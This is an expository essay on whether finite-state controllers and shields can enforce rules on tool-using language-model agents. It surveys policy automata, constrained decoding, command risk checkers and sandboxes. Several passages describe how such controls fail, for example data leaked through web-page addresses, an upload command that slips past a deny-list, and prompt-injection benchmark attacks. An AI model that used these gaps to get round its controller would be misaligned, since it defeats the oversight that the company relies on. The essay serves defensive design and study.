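# Can a finite-state controller govern a language-model agent with an open-ended action space?

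## The agent, the controller and what governing would mean

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model only writes text, but some of that text is a request to open a file, send an email or run a command, which the software performs before returning the result. Since the model can write any text, it can request actions that nobody anticipated when the system went into service. A finite-state controller is an older and much simpler device that is always in one of a fixed number of states. That state is its only record of the past, and the controller uses it to allow or block the next action. Whether such a controller can govern an agent with open-ended actions depends partly on mathematics and partly on what "govern" should mean.

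### The agent loop and an office assistant

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. The software first assembles a context from instructions, a list of available tools, the conversation so far and the user's request. It converts this text into tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the model produces new tokens one after another. These form either a final answer or a tool call, a proposed action consisting of a tool's name and its arguments. The software executes any tool call, appends the output to the context and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of another call. A single request can lead to hundreds of calls, and Bolin notes that the main product is often the files the agent changed rather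 than the final message.

Take an office assistant with four tools: `read_file(path)`, `send_email(to, body)`, `transfer(to, amount)` and `run_command(command)`. The company that uses it sets two rules.

- Rule 1: once the assistant has read a confidential file, it sends nothing outside the company.
- Rule 2: no recipient gets more than 500 euros a day.

The example closely resembles one in *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), where an assistant for email and payments works under a daily cap for each recipient.

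Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise a draft contract and email the summary to the client. The model proposes `read_file` with the contract's path, and the software runs the call and adds the text to the context. The model then proposes `send_email` with the client's address and a summary. If the contract is confidential, Rule 1 forbids that email, and the controller has to stop it before it reaches the mail server. The controller is a machine outside the model that receives each proposed call and decides whether the software executes it.

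### A machine with two states

A finite-state machine has a finite set of states Q, one of which is the starting state, a finite set of inputs Σ, and a transition function δ: Q × Σ → Q that gives the next state for each state and input. A subway turnstile is the textbook example. Its states are locked and unlocked, and its inputs are coin and push. A coin unlocks a locked turnstile. A push on the unlocked arm lets one passenger through and locks the arm again. A push on a locked arm changes nothing, and neither does a coin when the turnstile is already unlocked. The machine stores only its current state, so it has no count of coins or record of who went through.

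A controller also needs a list of the inputs it permits in each state. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) write this as a map from each state to a set of allowed actions, which they call a shield. They use "controller" for the language model itself, as control engineers would, but here the word always means the machine outside the model.

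A machine for something very close to Rule 1 existed long before language-model agents. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), drew a two-state automaton for the policy that a program may send no messages after it has read a file. Its states are "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it from one to the other, and in "file read" it has no transition for a send, so it rejects any run that attempts one. Rule 1 is narrower, because it concerns only confidential files and only recipients outside the company, but the machine has the same shape:

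| State | Call reads a confidential file | Call sends something outside | Any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (start) | allow, go to Exposed | allow, stay | allow, stay |
| Exposed | allow, stay | block, stay | allow, stay |

Rule 2 asks for more memory, namely a running total for each recipient, and nobody knows beforehand how many recipients there will be.

The table's column headings matter more than its rows. Schneider allows the set of inputs to be infinite and labels the automaton's edges with predicates instead of the single inputs used in the turnstile. A predicate is a computable test that answers yes or no for every possible input, so the label "not Send" covers infinitely many program steps. Unlimited variety in the inputs is therefore no obstacle in itself, even for a machine with two states. The difficulty is writing a test that can take any tool call and correctly determine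 whether it sends something outside the company. An action class is a set of calls that the controller treats as the same input, and everything the controller achieves depends on how well these classes match what the calls do.

### What is open-ended about the actions

The agent's actions are enumerable in the mathematical sense. A model's vocabulary of tokens is finite, so one can list all strings of one token, then all strings of two, and so on, and the list will include every tool call the model could write. A cap on length makes the list finite but hardly usable, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens yields 10^100 different strings of twenty tokens. Ray describes the action space more cleanly, as a finite set of action types, such as `transfer`, each with a fixed number of slots for data. The set of actions is infinite if infinitely many data values can fill the slots.

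There is no finite list, drawn up before the agent starts, that states what each call will do. Length is one reason, and another is that the names of the tools can change. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which agents reach tools on outside servers, allows a server's set of tools to vary over time, and Bolin notes that servers can announce a changed list during a conversation. The text of a call also often doesn't show its effect. For example, `run_command("./cleanup.sh")` does whatever the script contains that day.

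So one has to distinguish between the tokens the model writes, the tool call they form and the effect of executing it. Finite-state machines already work at the level of tokens. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) describes a server that restricts a model's replies to a grammar for tool calls. In the strict version, the grammar fixes every tool's parameter names and the types of their values, which takes 1,106 states on the vocabulary of Qwen, a family of open models. Such a machine can ensure that a transfer has an amount and that the amount is a number, but this doesn't prevent a transfer of fifty thousand.

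*MENTOR* (2026) also acts on tokens, but for a different purpose. Its "token shield" shifts the probabilities of the next token while the model writes a tool's name and arguments. The list of unsafe names and values comes from evaluating tool calls against the run so far, so the changes to token probabilities depend on a judgement about calls. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks calls against formally specified policies, similarly separates whether an action is well-formed from whether it is permitted, since permission may depend on earlier actions, the state of a database or a prior authorization.

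At the level of the call, the controller receives a tool's name and some arguments. In a sample request from the July release of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the name is `search` and the argument is a query for "otters". The call's effects could include an index returning a page about otters, the server's operator gaining a record of the query, or the tool doing something unrelated to its name. The controller gets information about these effects only if something reports them.

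### Workflows, controllers and learned models

Engineers put state machines around agents for at least three purposes, and the literature uses much the same vocabulary for all of them.

In a workflow, the machine determines which step comes next. In a December 2024 guide to building agents, Anthropic distinguished workflows, where predefined code paths connect the model and its tools, from agents, where the model directs its own process. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that many production systems are now explicit graphs with permissible transitions. In *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for engineering simulations, the planning agent starts in a state called ANALYSIS, moves to ASK_HUMAN when it needs information or a review, and reaches ACCEPT once the engineer approves the plan. Within a state, the agent reasons, calls tools and reads the results as other agents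 do. The machine orders the phases but does not evaluate individual tool calls.

A controller permits or blocks actions. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy describes the allowed sequences of tool calls, and a proposed call goes through only if the history plus that call is still the beginning of an allowed sequence. A single system can be part workflow and part controller. Mui's *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* describes an early refund agent at Salesforce that accepted the phrase "my very valid and very verified email" as proof of identity. The company then put the process into a graph that allows the refund step only after a verification function has returned success. The graph is mostly a workflow, but it acts as a controller when it blocks unverified refunds.

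A descriptive model is a machine that researchers learn from logs. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduced each message in an agent's log to an activity, typically the name of the tool, and merged all points in the logs that follow the same activity. They obtained machines of 7 to 43 states from twelve public datasets. These machines help predict whether a run will fail, with a score of up to 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *ATLAS* (2026) similarly recovers behavioural models from agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses. Such machines don't forbid anything. Cho and colleagues built theirs from failed runs as well as successful ones, so an agent's mistakes can appear in them as ordinary transitions. Switching such a machine to blocking would not enforce Rule 1 either, because its state records only the latest activity.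 If the assistant reads a contract and then searches the web, the machine is in the same "search" state as it would be if the assistant had not read a contract.

Of these uses, only the controller is claimed to enforce a rule on actions, and enforcing a state has measurably different effects from displaying it. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) gave agents a procurement plan whose steps they had to perform once each, in a permitted order, while the user cancelled some steps and mentioned finished ones again. With Qwen3-235B and no reasoning before each turn, strict success over whole episodes was 0.38 when the model had only the transcript and 0.55 when it also saw an accurate checklist. In one episode, the model wrote that the checklist showed a step as done, then booked the step again. Success rose to 0.84 when a state machine issued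 an instruction each turn, and to 0.98 when a gate also refused actions that violated the state. When the model reasoned before each turn, these gaps narrowed, and adding the gate to the instructions no longer made a significant difference. Enforcement can also reduce performance. On a benchmark where deciding when to act requires interpreting free text, a smaller model did worse behind a gate that enforced that judgement than with its raw transcript.

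### What would count as governing

A controller may be able to govern an agent without modeling its intentions, just as a turnstile governs a crowd by responding to the same two inputs from everyone. The bound that Baheri and Wei derive holds, under their assumptions, for every model behind the shield, so a company can change the model without redoing the analysis. Mui makes a similar point from practice, noting that when a function decides whether a customer is verified, clever wording can't sway the decision. There is also some evidence that agents behave more regularly than "open-ended" suggests. On one benchmark for customer-service agents, Cho and colleagues built a single machine from the logs of four language models, and it replayed all of their runs without error. However, they reduced the logs to activities, which discarded most of the arguments needed to tell a harmless email from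 a leak.

But a turnstile works because there is a fence on either side of it and because walking through the gate is what the operator cares about. Neither condition is guaranteed with an agent. Suppose a controller has a "read-only phase" in which the assistant may open files and look up web pages but may not send email. A capable agent can still put a paragraph of the contract into the address of a web page it looks up, which gives the paragraph to whoever runs that page. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) gave a more direct example in March. The protocol lets a server mark a tool as read-only, but the server can still delete the user's files when the tool is used. They therefore treat such marks as hints and rely on network controls and sandboxes for hard guarantees. They add that the risk of a tool such as `search_emails` depends on which other tools the agent has in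 the same session, which a label on the tool itself cannot show.

Both intuitions are partly right, and when we judge a controller, the strength of one should not hide the weakness of the other. We can reasonably say that a controller meaningfully governs an agent if it passes three tests.

1. Soundness: whatever the model proposes, no run breaks the formal rule.
2. Usefulness: the agent can still do the work it is there to do.
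3. Effect: the guarantee covers what happens in the world, and not merely the labels in the controller's tables.

Ray defines soundness over every possible stream of proposals, so it holds whether the model is confused or hostile. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. Baheri and Wei note that a shield that permits only halting always meets the safety target, and they call it "safe and useless". Schneider had already made the general point that ruling out more behaviour never breaks a rule of this kind, even when all behaviour is ruled out.

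Ray's counterpart to soundness is transparency, which requires that a controller never block or alter behaviour that complies with the rule. Transparency is different from usefulness. A controller that occasionally stops a harmless email is not transparent, but it may still be useful to the office. If the rule is too strict, even a transparent controller can stop the assistant from doing its job. Under Rule 1 as it stands, an assistant that reads one confidential file can never write to customers again, because the table has no way back from Exposed to Clean.

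The table for Rule 1 also shows how the test of effect can fail while the other tests are met. Suppose its author knew of no way to send data except `send_email` and left `run_command` under "any other call". The assistant reads the contract, the controller moves to Exposed and correctly blocks the email to the client. The model, still trying to finish its task, then proposes a command that uploads the summary to a file-sharing site, and the controller allows it. No violation has occurred according to the table's labels, but the summary has left the company. Blocking `run_command` in the Exposed state would prevent this, but it would also block every harmless command the assistant needs for the rest of its work.

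## Sorting unlimited actions into a finite number of classes

A finite-state controller can sort calls into only a finite number of classes, however many different calls the model can write. In each state, the controller either blocks a call and stays in that state, or allows it and moves to a state, which may be the same one. Two calls belong to the same class if they have the same outcome in every state. With two states, a call has three possible outcomes in each, so there are at most nine classes. With n states, there are at most (n + 1)^n.

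### Edges that carry tests

Schneider used the term "transition predicates" for the tests on the edges of his automata. When a program is about to take a step, the enforcement mechanism evaluates the predicates on the edges that leave the current state and follows an edge whose predicate is true. If none is true, it stops the program, whereas a controller for an agent would usually refuse the call and let the model try something else. A predicate must be either true or false for every input, including tool calls with missing arguments. "The address in `to` belongs to an employee" has no obvious truth value for a call that has no `to`, so whoever writes the predicate has to decide whether it is true or false for such a call.

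*The power of symbolic automata and transducers* (D'Antoni and Veanes, 2017) surveys symbolic automata, a later and more general form of the same idea. A symbolic automaton takes its predicates from a Boolean algebra, which here means a collection of tests that can be joined with "and", "or" and "not", together with a procedure that determines whether any input satisfies a given combination. Schneider's mechanism only has to run a test on the current step, whereas this extra procedure lets an engineer check the whole machine before it goes into service. The machine is ambiguous if some input satisfies the tests on two edges that lead from one state to different states, and it has a gap if some input satisfies none of the tests on the edges leaving a state. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (2025) treats symbolic automata that also produce an output at each step. A controller has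 this form, with its verdict as the output.

### When two calls may share a class

Two calls a and b may share a class exactly when both of these conditions hold in every state:

- the controller gives a and b the same verdict;
- the states it reaches after a and after b are equivalent, so that no later sequence of calls would get different verdicts from one than from the other.

If a condition fails in some state, a controller that cannot tell a from b will treat one of them wrongly, either at once or at some later call. If both conditions hold everywhere, one can replace a with b at any point in any run and every later verdict stays the same. Here is the test applied to Rule 1, which forbids sending anything outside the company after a confidential read:

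| Example call | In Clean | In Exposed | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file("contracts/draft.docx")`, confidential | allow, go to Exposed | allow, stay | confidential read |
| `read_file("hr/salaries.xlsx")`, confidential | allow, go to Exposed | allow, stay | confidential read |
| `send_email("lee@client.example", …)` | allow, stay | block, stay | outside send |
| `send_email("anna@firm.example", …)`, a colleague | allow, stay | allow, stay | everything else |
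| `read_file("canteen/menu.txt")` | allow, stay | allow, stay | everything else |

Each class contains infinitely many calls, since the body of an email can be any text. Reading the canteen menu and writing to a colleague belong to the same class, although they use different tools and serve different purposes. Two emails that differ only in the address can belong to different classes. These two emails behave identically in Clean, and reading the contract and reading the menu behave identically in Exposed, so the designer has to compare calls in both states. A designer who compared only verdicts would merge all file reads, because the controller allows them all in both states, and the resulting machine would never leave Clean.

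D'Antoni and Veanes describe a mechanical way to find the classes. Their method forms every combination of true and false answers to the predicates on the machine's edges and keeps those that some input satisfies, which they call minterms. In their example, the tests "positive" and "odd" divide the integers into four minterms, and no machine that uses only those tests can distinguish 1 from 3. If a deterministic machine has no two equivalent states and at most one edge from any state to any other, its minterms are the same classes that the merging test gives.

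Rule 1 uses two tests, "reads a confidential file" and "sends something outside", which give four combinations. The table has only three classes because none of its calls does both. Suppose the company adds a tool `forward_file(path, to)`, and the model proposes to forward the draft contract to the client. The controller allows both confidential reads and outside sends in Clean, so it would allow this call under either class, and the contract could leave with the assistant's first action. Forwarding a confidential file to an outsider needs its own class, which the controller blocks in both states. The company could have caught the problem when it added the tool by checking whether any call satisfies both tests.

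The number of minterms can double with every predicate, so twenty independent tests can produce more than a million. *Reasoning about Regular Properties* (2023), a comparison of automata tools, notes that automata that list every class explicitly stop scaling when this happens. This is much less of a problem for a running controller than for analysis done beforehand, because the controller only has to evaluate its tests on the current call.

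Rule 2, which caps transfers at 500 euros a day for each recipient, fails the merging test. If a recipient has already received 400 euros that day, the cap permits a transfer of 100 euros but forbids one of 101, so the two amounts need separate classes. The same argument separates every pair of amounts up to 500 euros, so each recipient needs 500 classes even if all transfers are in whole euros. Recipients cannot share these classes, because a payment to one does not reduce another's allowance. With an unlimited number of recipients, no finite set of classes is enough, and the controller needs counters in addition to its states.

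### Permitting by list and forbidding by list

The table for Rule 1 allows "everything else", so it is a list of forbidden actions, and its effectiveness depends on how well its author knows the system. Schneider pointed out that his own automaton works only if its predicate for sending covers every way to send a message, including ways deep inside the program. If the controller refuses by default, the author instead lists the calls known to be harmless, and the controller blocks any call that matches no entry.

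The two kinds of list differ when the controller can't classify an action. "Block the email if the recipient is outside the company" and "block the email unless the recipient is inside" give the same result for every address the controller can place, but the first rule lets through an email to an address it can't place, and the second blocks it. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), which describes a compiler that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, includes this difference in its rule format. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while its predicate holds, so a missing fact lets the call through silently, whereas a "precondition" blocks the call until its predicate holds, so a missing fact stops it. The compiler prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorization.

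To give Rule 1 this default, we split "everything else" into calls known to be harmless, such as reading a file marked as public or writing to an employee, and calls the controller doesn't recognise. The controller blocks unrecognised calls in both states, because they might read a confidential file, send something outside, or both. The merging test then puts them in the same class as forwarding a contract to the client, so four classes are enough. The previous section's command, which uploaded a summary to a file-sharing site, would have fallen into this class even though nobody had thought of file-sharing sites.

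An unforeseen call can still get through if one of the permitted classes is too wide. For example, the address `project-x@firm.example` looks internal, but it may be a mailing list that includes the client. *Sapien*, which generates a separate policy for each task, has a similar problem with tool arguments. Its policies refuse any tool they don't mention, but they don't constrain arguments they don't mention. In one case, the language model that wrote the policy got a parameter's name wrong, so the real parameter could take any value.

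Refusing actions by default prevents some useful work, and sometimes a great deal. Yu and colleagues ran their checks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the data an agent reads. A rule for the Slack tasks tested an argument that the guarded tool did not have. The software treated the missing argument as a "no", so the rule never fired, and attacks went through in 15 of 105 cases. Replacing the test with a broader one that refuses any target the user has not named stopped all 15, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Yu and colleagues trace nearly all such losses to legitimate tasks in which the agent has to act on a target it finds by reading, such as a name in a message. An attacker can supply a target in the same way, so checking where the name came from can't distinguish a legitimate target from a malicious one.

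*TACT-Bench* (2026) reports results for each defense on 1,242 conversations that contained no attack. One defense, Tool-Guard, blocked something in 2.6% of them, and the task authorized none of the calls it blocked. Another, Policy-Guard, holds calls until the conversation has completed a checklist of steps such as explicit confirmation, and it blocked something in 24.7%. It later released 175 authorized calls, as a checklist should, but it never approved another 147 authorized calls. Of the 101 conversations where this happened, 100 failed. Policy-Guard did not cause all of these failures, since only 83 more conversations failed with it (174) than with no defense (91).

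To recover from a wrong refusal, an agent needs another way to do the job. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office tasks with hundreds of tools, agents under *Sapien* got past 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, where the tasks are short, agents made an allowed call after only 17 of 54 refusals. Most of the 54 blocked the only action that could have completed the task, such as changing a scheduled payment.

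### How fine the classes should be

The coarsest useful way to sort calls is by tool name. The controller doesn't need to examine the arguments, but it misclassifies calls when a tool has both permitted and forbidden uses. The emails to Lee and Anna in the table both use `send_email`, so a controller that sorts by name can't apply Rule 1 correctly to both. If it treats all email as an outside send, the assistant can't write to its own colleagues after a confidential read. If it treats all email as harmless, the assistant can send the contract to the client.

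Conditions on the arguments separate these two emails, provided the controller has a list of the company's addresses. For numbers, the conditions are usually intervals. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) gives the standard construction, in which the conditions are ranges of natural numbers and combinations of those ranges. For example, a limit of 500 euros on single transfers divides all amounts into two classes, 0 to 500 and 501 upwards, whereas sorting by name alone would put a transfer of 50 euros in the same class as one of 50,000.

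The measured benefit of finer sorting varies widely, depending on whether the attack uses a tool that the user's task requires. *Sapien* compared its policies with lists of permitted tool names, and a language model wrote both afresh for each task. An attack counted as ruled out if no permitted sequence of calls could achieve the attacker's goal, even with the attacker in complete control of the agent. On AgentDojo, the name lists ruled out 82.7% to 86.8% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, and the finer policies ruled out 93.2% to 95.2%. On Toolathlon, the figures for 212 attacks were 32.4% and 64.6%. *Sapien* supplied its own attacks for Toolathlon and aimed them at tools that the user's task required. A list of names can't withhold a tool that the task needs, but it can often block an attack that needs some other tool.

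*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports a result closer to AgentDojo's. On 76 test tasks, a filter that had a language model pick the relevant tools beforehand reduced successful attacks to 6.5%. Agents completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks with the filter and 67.1% without any defense. Limits on arguments and on the order of calls gained only a few more points. The evidence on how many tasks those finer limits cause to fail is weak, because it comes from replaying old logs and counting a task as failed whenever the policy would have blocked one of its calls. A live agent might have found another way to complete the task.

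*Sapien* shows that finer classes can block less useful work, even though they impose more conditions. One task was to work through an emailed to-do list. The name list excluded `send_email` because including it would have permitted any email to anyone, so the task failed when an item called for a reply. The finer policy permitted email only to the to-do list's sender. But finer tests can be wrong in more ways. One policy required the user's wording, "London Luxury Hotel", when the database called the place "London Luxury".

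The finest sorting depends on what an argument contains. Rule 1 as written doesn't require this. In Exposed, the controller blocks an email to the client whether it quotes the contract price or proposes a time for lunch, so the two emails pass the merging test and belong in one class. If the company relaxed the rule to forbid only the sending of confidential information, the emails would need separate classes, and telling them apart would require reading the text. Most of the attacks that the finest policies in the *Sapien* experiments failed to rule out also depended on the meaning of text (82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon). That count is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes that an attacker can fool every check that relies on a language model reading untrusted material. Such checks need judgement and can make errors.

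The rule should therefore determine how finely actions are classified. Classes finer than the merging test requires need extra tests, which can go wrong and never change a correct verdict. Coarser classes force the controller to be too strict or too lax with some calls. How closely the classes can match the rule depends on the tools. The arguments of `transfer(to, amount)` show what the call will do, but the single argument of `run_command` is a program, whose effect can be hard to predict.

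### Automata that choose the next token

Restricting a model's tokens with an automaton while it writes a call is called constrained decoding. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Before each new token, a program tests whether adding each token in the vocabulary to the text so far would satisfy the constraint. It sets the probability of those that fail to zero, and the model's next token comes from the rest. *ChopChop* (2025) defines the condition precisely. A partial text ω is acceptable when some continuation ω′ makes ωω′ satisfy Φ, the constraint on finished texts.

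For the office assistant, the automaton would permit only tokens that begin `read_file`, `send_email`, `transfer` or `run_command` at the start of a call. After `send_`, it would permit only tokens that continue with `email`, and after the opening bracket it would require an address. Because the automaton refuses tokens by default, it guarantees the form of the call, so the model can't name a tool that doesn't exist.

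Constraining a model's output to well-formed calls does little to make it choose the right call. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the Llama and Mistral models produced well-formed calls every time even without the constraint, and that adding it changed the share of calls with the expected function and arguments by 0.0 percentage points. With Qwen3-8B, the constraint raised the share of well-formed calls by 15.5 points and the share of correct ones by 5.5. The smaller gain is roughly what we would expect if the constraint fixed the formatting of some calls that were otherwise correct.

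A constraint on form can make a worse action more likely. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) concerns routers, which are models that pick a tool for each request and should pick none when none fits. If the grammar contains only the names of tools, the router can't answer "no tool" and may respond to a legal question by calling a weather service. A model can still give up when a controller refuses its finished call, but a token constraint can force it to write some permitted call, so the grammar needs an explicit way to decline.

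Some methods also enforce semantic conditions during decoding, such as correct types in generated code, but *AGDecode* (2026) notes that they are much more complex and slower than grammars. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) states that finite automata, even with a stack, are too weak when what may come next depends on context, as it does in most programming languages. All these methods constrain only the text. A grammar can limit `amount` to numbers up to 500, but a well-formed transfer of 500 euros will still violate Rule 2 if the recipient was paid that morning.

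### What a predicate has to know

A test that determines a verdict must return its answer before the software executes the call, using only information the controller has at that moment. In Ray's model, this information consists of the proposed action, the history of actions already carried out, and an outside source's answers to a fixed set of questions. Yu and colleagues restrict the sources further. Their software accepts facts from the fields of tool results and from the user's messages, but never from the model's claims. If a model is tricked into asserting that the user approved a transfer, the software doesn't count that assertion as approval.

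"Reads a confidential file" meets this requirement if the company keeps a list of confidential paths. It fails for a tool such as `search_files(query)`, because nobody knows which documents a search will return until it has run. This is less of a problem under Rule 1, whose table allows confidential reads in both states, so the predicate affects only the state after the read, not whether the read is allowed. The controller can let the search run, inspect the labels of the returned documents, and move to Exposed if any are confidential before it checks another call. *Sapien* works this way, checking each call before it runs and updating the state once the result arrives. If the documents carry no labels, the cautious choice is to count every search as a confidential read, but then the assistant can't send anything to customers after a search.

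The controller must determine whether an email "sends something outside" before it is sent, because an email can't be recalled once the mail server has accepted it. For `project-x@firm.example`, the answer depends on who is on the mailing list, which is stored on the mail server. A controller that can query the server can check whether the message would leave the company, as the company intended. A controller that has access only to the address can check whether it ends in `firm.example`, so it enforces that rule instead.

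## Actions that are programs: shell commands and generated code

A single call to `run_command` can read a contract, send it to a client and delete the original, because its argument is a program. Even the full text of the command may not be enough to classify it. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that proposes `make clean && make` to remove old build files and recompile a project. What `make clean` deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile. In one workspace the command deletes only the build folder, and in another it deletes the source code and the project's history. These calls need separate classes under the merging test, but their text is identical, so no test on the text can separate them. An editing tool is easier to classify because its calls specify what will change in the file.

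A more thorough checker could read the Makefile and every script it calls before accepting or rejecting the command. This would catch many harmful commands, but even the most thorough checker would miss some.

### Why no procedure can classify every program

Suppose the company wants a procedure D that takes any program and always answers, after a finite time, whether that program would ever send something outside. With D we could also find out whether any program q, started on any input x, eventually halts or runs forever. We would write a new program p that does two things:

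1. It simulates q on x step by step, without carrying out any send that q attempts.
2. If the simulation ends, it sends an email to an outside address.

This program p sends something exactly when q halts on x. We could therefore use D's answer about p to determine whether q halts on x, without running p.

But no procedure can give that answer for every program. If a procedure H(q, x) could determine whether any program q halts on input x, we could write a program K that takes the text of a program q and computes H(q, q). K then runs forever if the result is "halts", and halts if the result is "runs forever". When K is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H(K, K) returns. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist, and therefore D cannot exist either.

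The same argument applies to deleting a file or reading a confidential one, since only the last step of p has to change. Rice's theorem is the general result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem applies to a program's behaviour and not to its text, so a checker can easily decide whether a command contains the word `curl`.

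The theorem does not strictly apply when a computer has finite memory, as all real ones do, and the company stops every command after thirty seconds, because we can then determine what a command does before it is stopped. But in general, this requires following the program through its steps with the same files and the same network replies, which amounts to running it.

The theorem also allows a checker that is right about most programs and sometimes returns "cannot tell". The checker can still be sound if it refuses those programs, as under the default refusal of the previous section, but it must then refuse some harmless ones. A checker that always reached a verdict, never passed a program that sends and never refused one that doesn't would be the impossible procedure D. So a checker that only examines programs before they run cannot be both sound and transparent. How much useful work this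 blocks depends on the programs that agents write, and can only be determined by measurement.

Finally, the theorem limits prediction but not enforcement. A monitor that watches a running program only has to detect a send when the program attempts it, without predicting whether the program ever will.

Engineers have responded to the problem by giving the agent narrower tools, analysing each command before it runs, enforcing rules at the boundary of the operating system, or running the command in a disposable copy of the environment and inspecting the result.

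### Narrower tools

The company could remove `run_command` and offer tools such as `convert_to_pdf(path)` and `count_words(path)` instead. If these tools work correctly, every call falls into a known class, and the controller doesn't need to analyze programs. But the agent then can't do anything that the company did not foresee. This may be acceptable for an office assistant, but it is a serious loss for an agent that writes software. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, could not compare their monitor with an existing pair of policy tools, Dogwood and Strands Box, on realistic coding tasks, partly because those tools come with a restricted shell that doesn't run arbitrary Linux programs or general Python code.

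A tool can also look narrower than it is. `run_tests()` may take no arguments, but it executes whatever test code the project contains, including code the agent just wrote.

### Reading the command before it runs

The most detailed recent evidence on analysing commands beforehand comes from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*. CARE checks one shell command at a time. It first rewrites the command into a standard form without executing any part of it. It then assigns scores between 0 and 1 for the kind of operation, the file paths involved, matches with a bank of 139 dangerous patterns, and the command's structure. The total is a weighted sum:

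score = 0.3 × operation + 0.3 × paths + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and denies one that scores 0.35 or more. Between these thresholds, it denies the command if one piece of evidence, such as a write to a protected path, is strong enough by itself. Otherwise it sends the command to a language model, which should deny it when in doubt.

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands, 220 of them dangerous. It caught 75.91% of the dangerous commands and blocked 0.91% of the safe ones, with an average delay of 2.32 milliseconds. On samples from another pool of harmless commands, some chosen because they looked dangerous, the false alarm rate rose to between 8.13% and 13.04%. Stricter settings catch more dangerous commands but also block many more safe ones. In the version without a language model, lowering the bottom threshold from 0.15 to 0.10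 raised the share of dangerous commands caught to 96.82% and the share of safe ones blocked from 1.82% to 23.10%.

Liu and colleagues apply these rates to a case in which dangerous commands are rare, 100 out of 10,000. CARE would stop about 76 of the dangerous commands and miss the other 24. It would also block about 90 harmless commands, so more than half of its refusals would be mistakes. A controller that relied on CARE would also not be sound, since each of the 24 missed commands could break the rule.

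In another experiment, Liu and colleagues ran 600 commands in an isolated environment. A language model had written the commands in response to prompts with harmful goals. Without a checker, 74.83% of them succeeded, compared with 52.5% with CARE and 37.33% with CARE's fixed rules alone. CARE's language model had released commands that the rules had flagged. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because the same model had written the commands it was judging.

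Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, found that a language model had the opposite effect. AgentTrust checks actions against 170 rules and can also consult a model. On 300 labelled cases, the rules alone missed 5.4% of the actions they should have blocked and raised false alarms on 2.3% of the safe ones. With the model, misses fell to 0.8% and false alarms rose to 9.0%. The results differ because CARE consults the model only about commands that the rules would otherwise block, so the model can only make the system more lenient. In Yang's test, the model reviewed everything that the rules had not blocked, and the system applied the more severe verdict, so the model could only make it stricter. The designer of a checker can therefore choose whether a model may add misses or false alarms.

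Yang's error rates are weaker evidence than those for CARE, because Yang both developed the rules and labelled the cases. AgentTrust also has a larger test set, of 630 cases, but Yang added rules after seeing which of these cases the system got wrong. AgentTrust reports the accuracy on this set as 96.7% in one place and 95.4% in another.

The main weakness of both systems is that they judge commands by their text, which better rules would not change. Yang gives the example of an upload command that takes its data from another program. The command may be harmless or catastrophic depending on the data, and a rule about its text can't distinguish the two cases. Wu and colleagues tested CARE on 102 tasks in which the harm lay in a tool that the command invoked. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the tasks without any checker and in 69.6% with CARE.

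CARE also keeps no memory of earlier commands, so it could not enforce Rule 1 by itself, though it could serve as a predicate on one of the controller's edges. AgentTrust looks for seven dangerous sequences of actions, such as reading sensitive data, encoding it and sending it. Switching this feature off changed none of Yang's accuracy results, but every test case was a single action, so the tests could not have shown any benefit.

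### A finite list at the operating-system boundary

A program can do any calculation on its own, but it normally has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, contact another machine or start another program. The kernel offers a fixed set of these calls, so the controller again has a finite list to work with. *ClawLess* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents at this level, notes that the set has become very stable over the years. A long script and a one-line command make the same kinds of call, and the kernel can allow or block each one when it arrives. The undecidability argument doesn't apply, because nobody has to predict what the program will do next.

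The list of system calls is finite, like the assistant's list of tools, but the calls take arguments, and the same call may need different permissions depending on its arguments. System calls are also much more detailed than the rules people write. *ClawLess* points out that a policy is written in terms of reading and writing files, while the kernel has several separate calls for opening and reading them, so someone has to write a translation between the two.

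A sandbox is the simplest way to use this boundary. It restricts a program and everything the program starts to a limited set of resources. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) specifies one by its guarantees instead of by a list of allowed commands. If P is the running program together with all its descendants, W a working folder, R a set of read-only paths and T a time limit, the guarantees are:

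- writes(P) ⊆ W
- reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ R
- net(P) = ∅
- running time of P ≤ T

In words, P changes files only in the working folder, reads only that folder and the read-only paths, has no network access and stops on time. These guarantees hold even if nobody understands what P does. Deployed systems use similar restrictions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, reports that agents such as Codex run each task with its own snapshot of the file system, limited network access and resource quotas.

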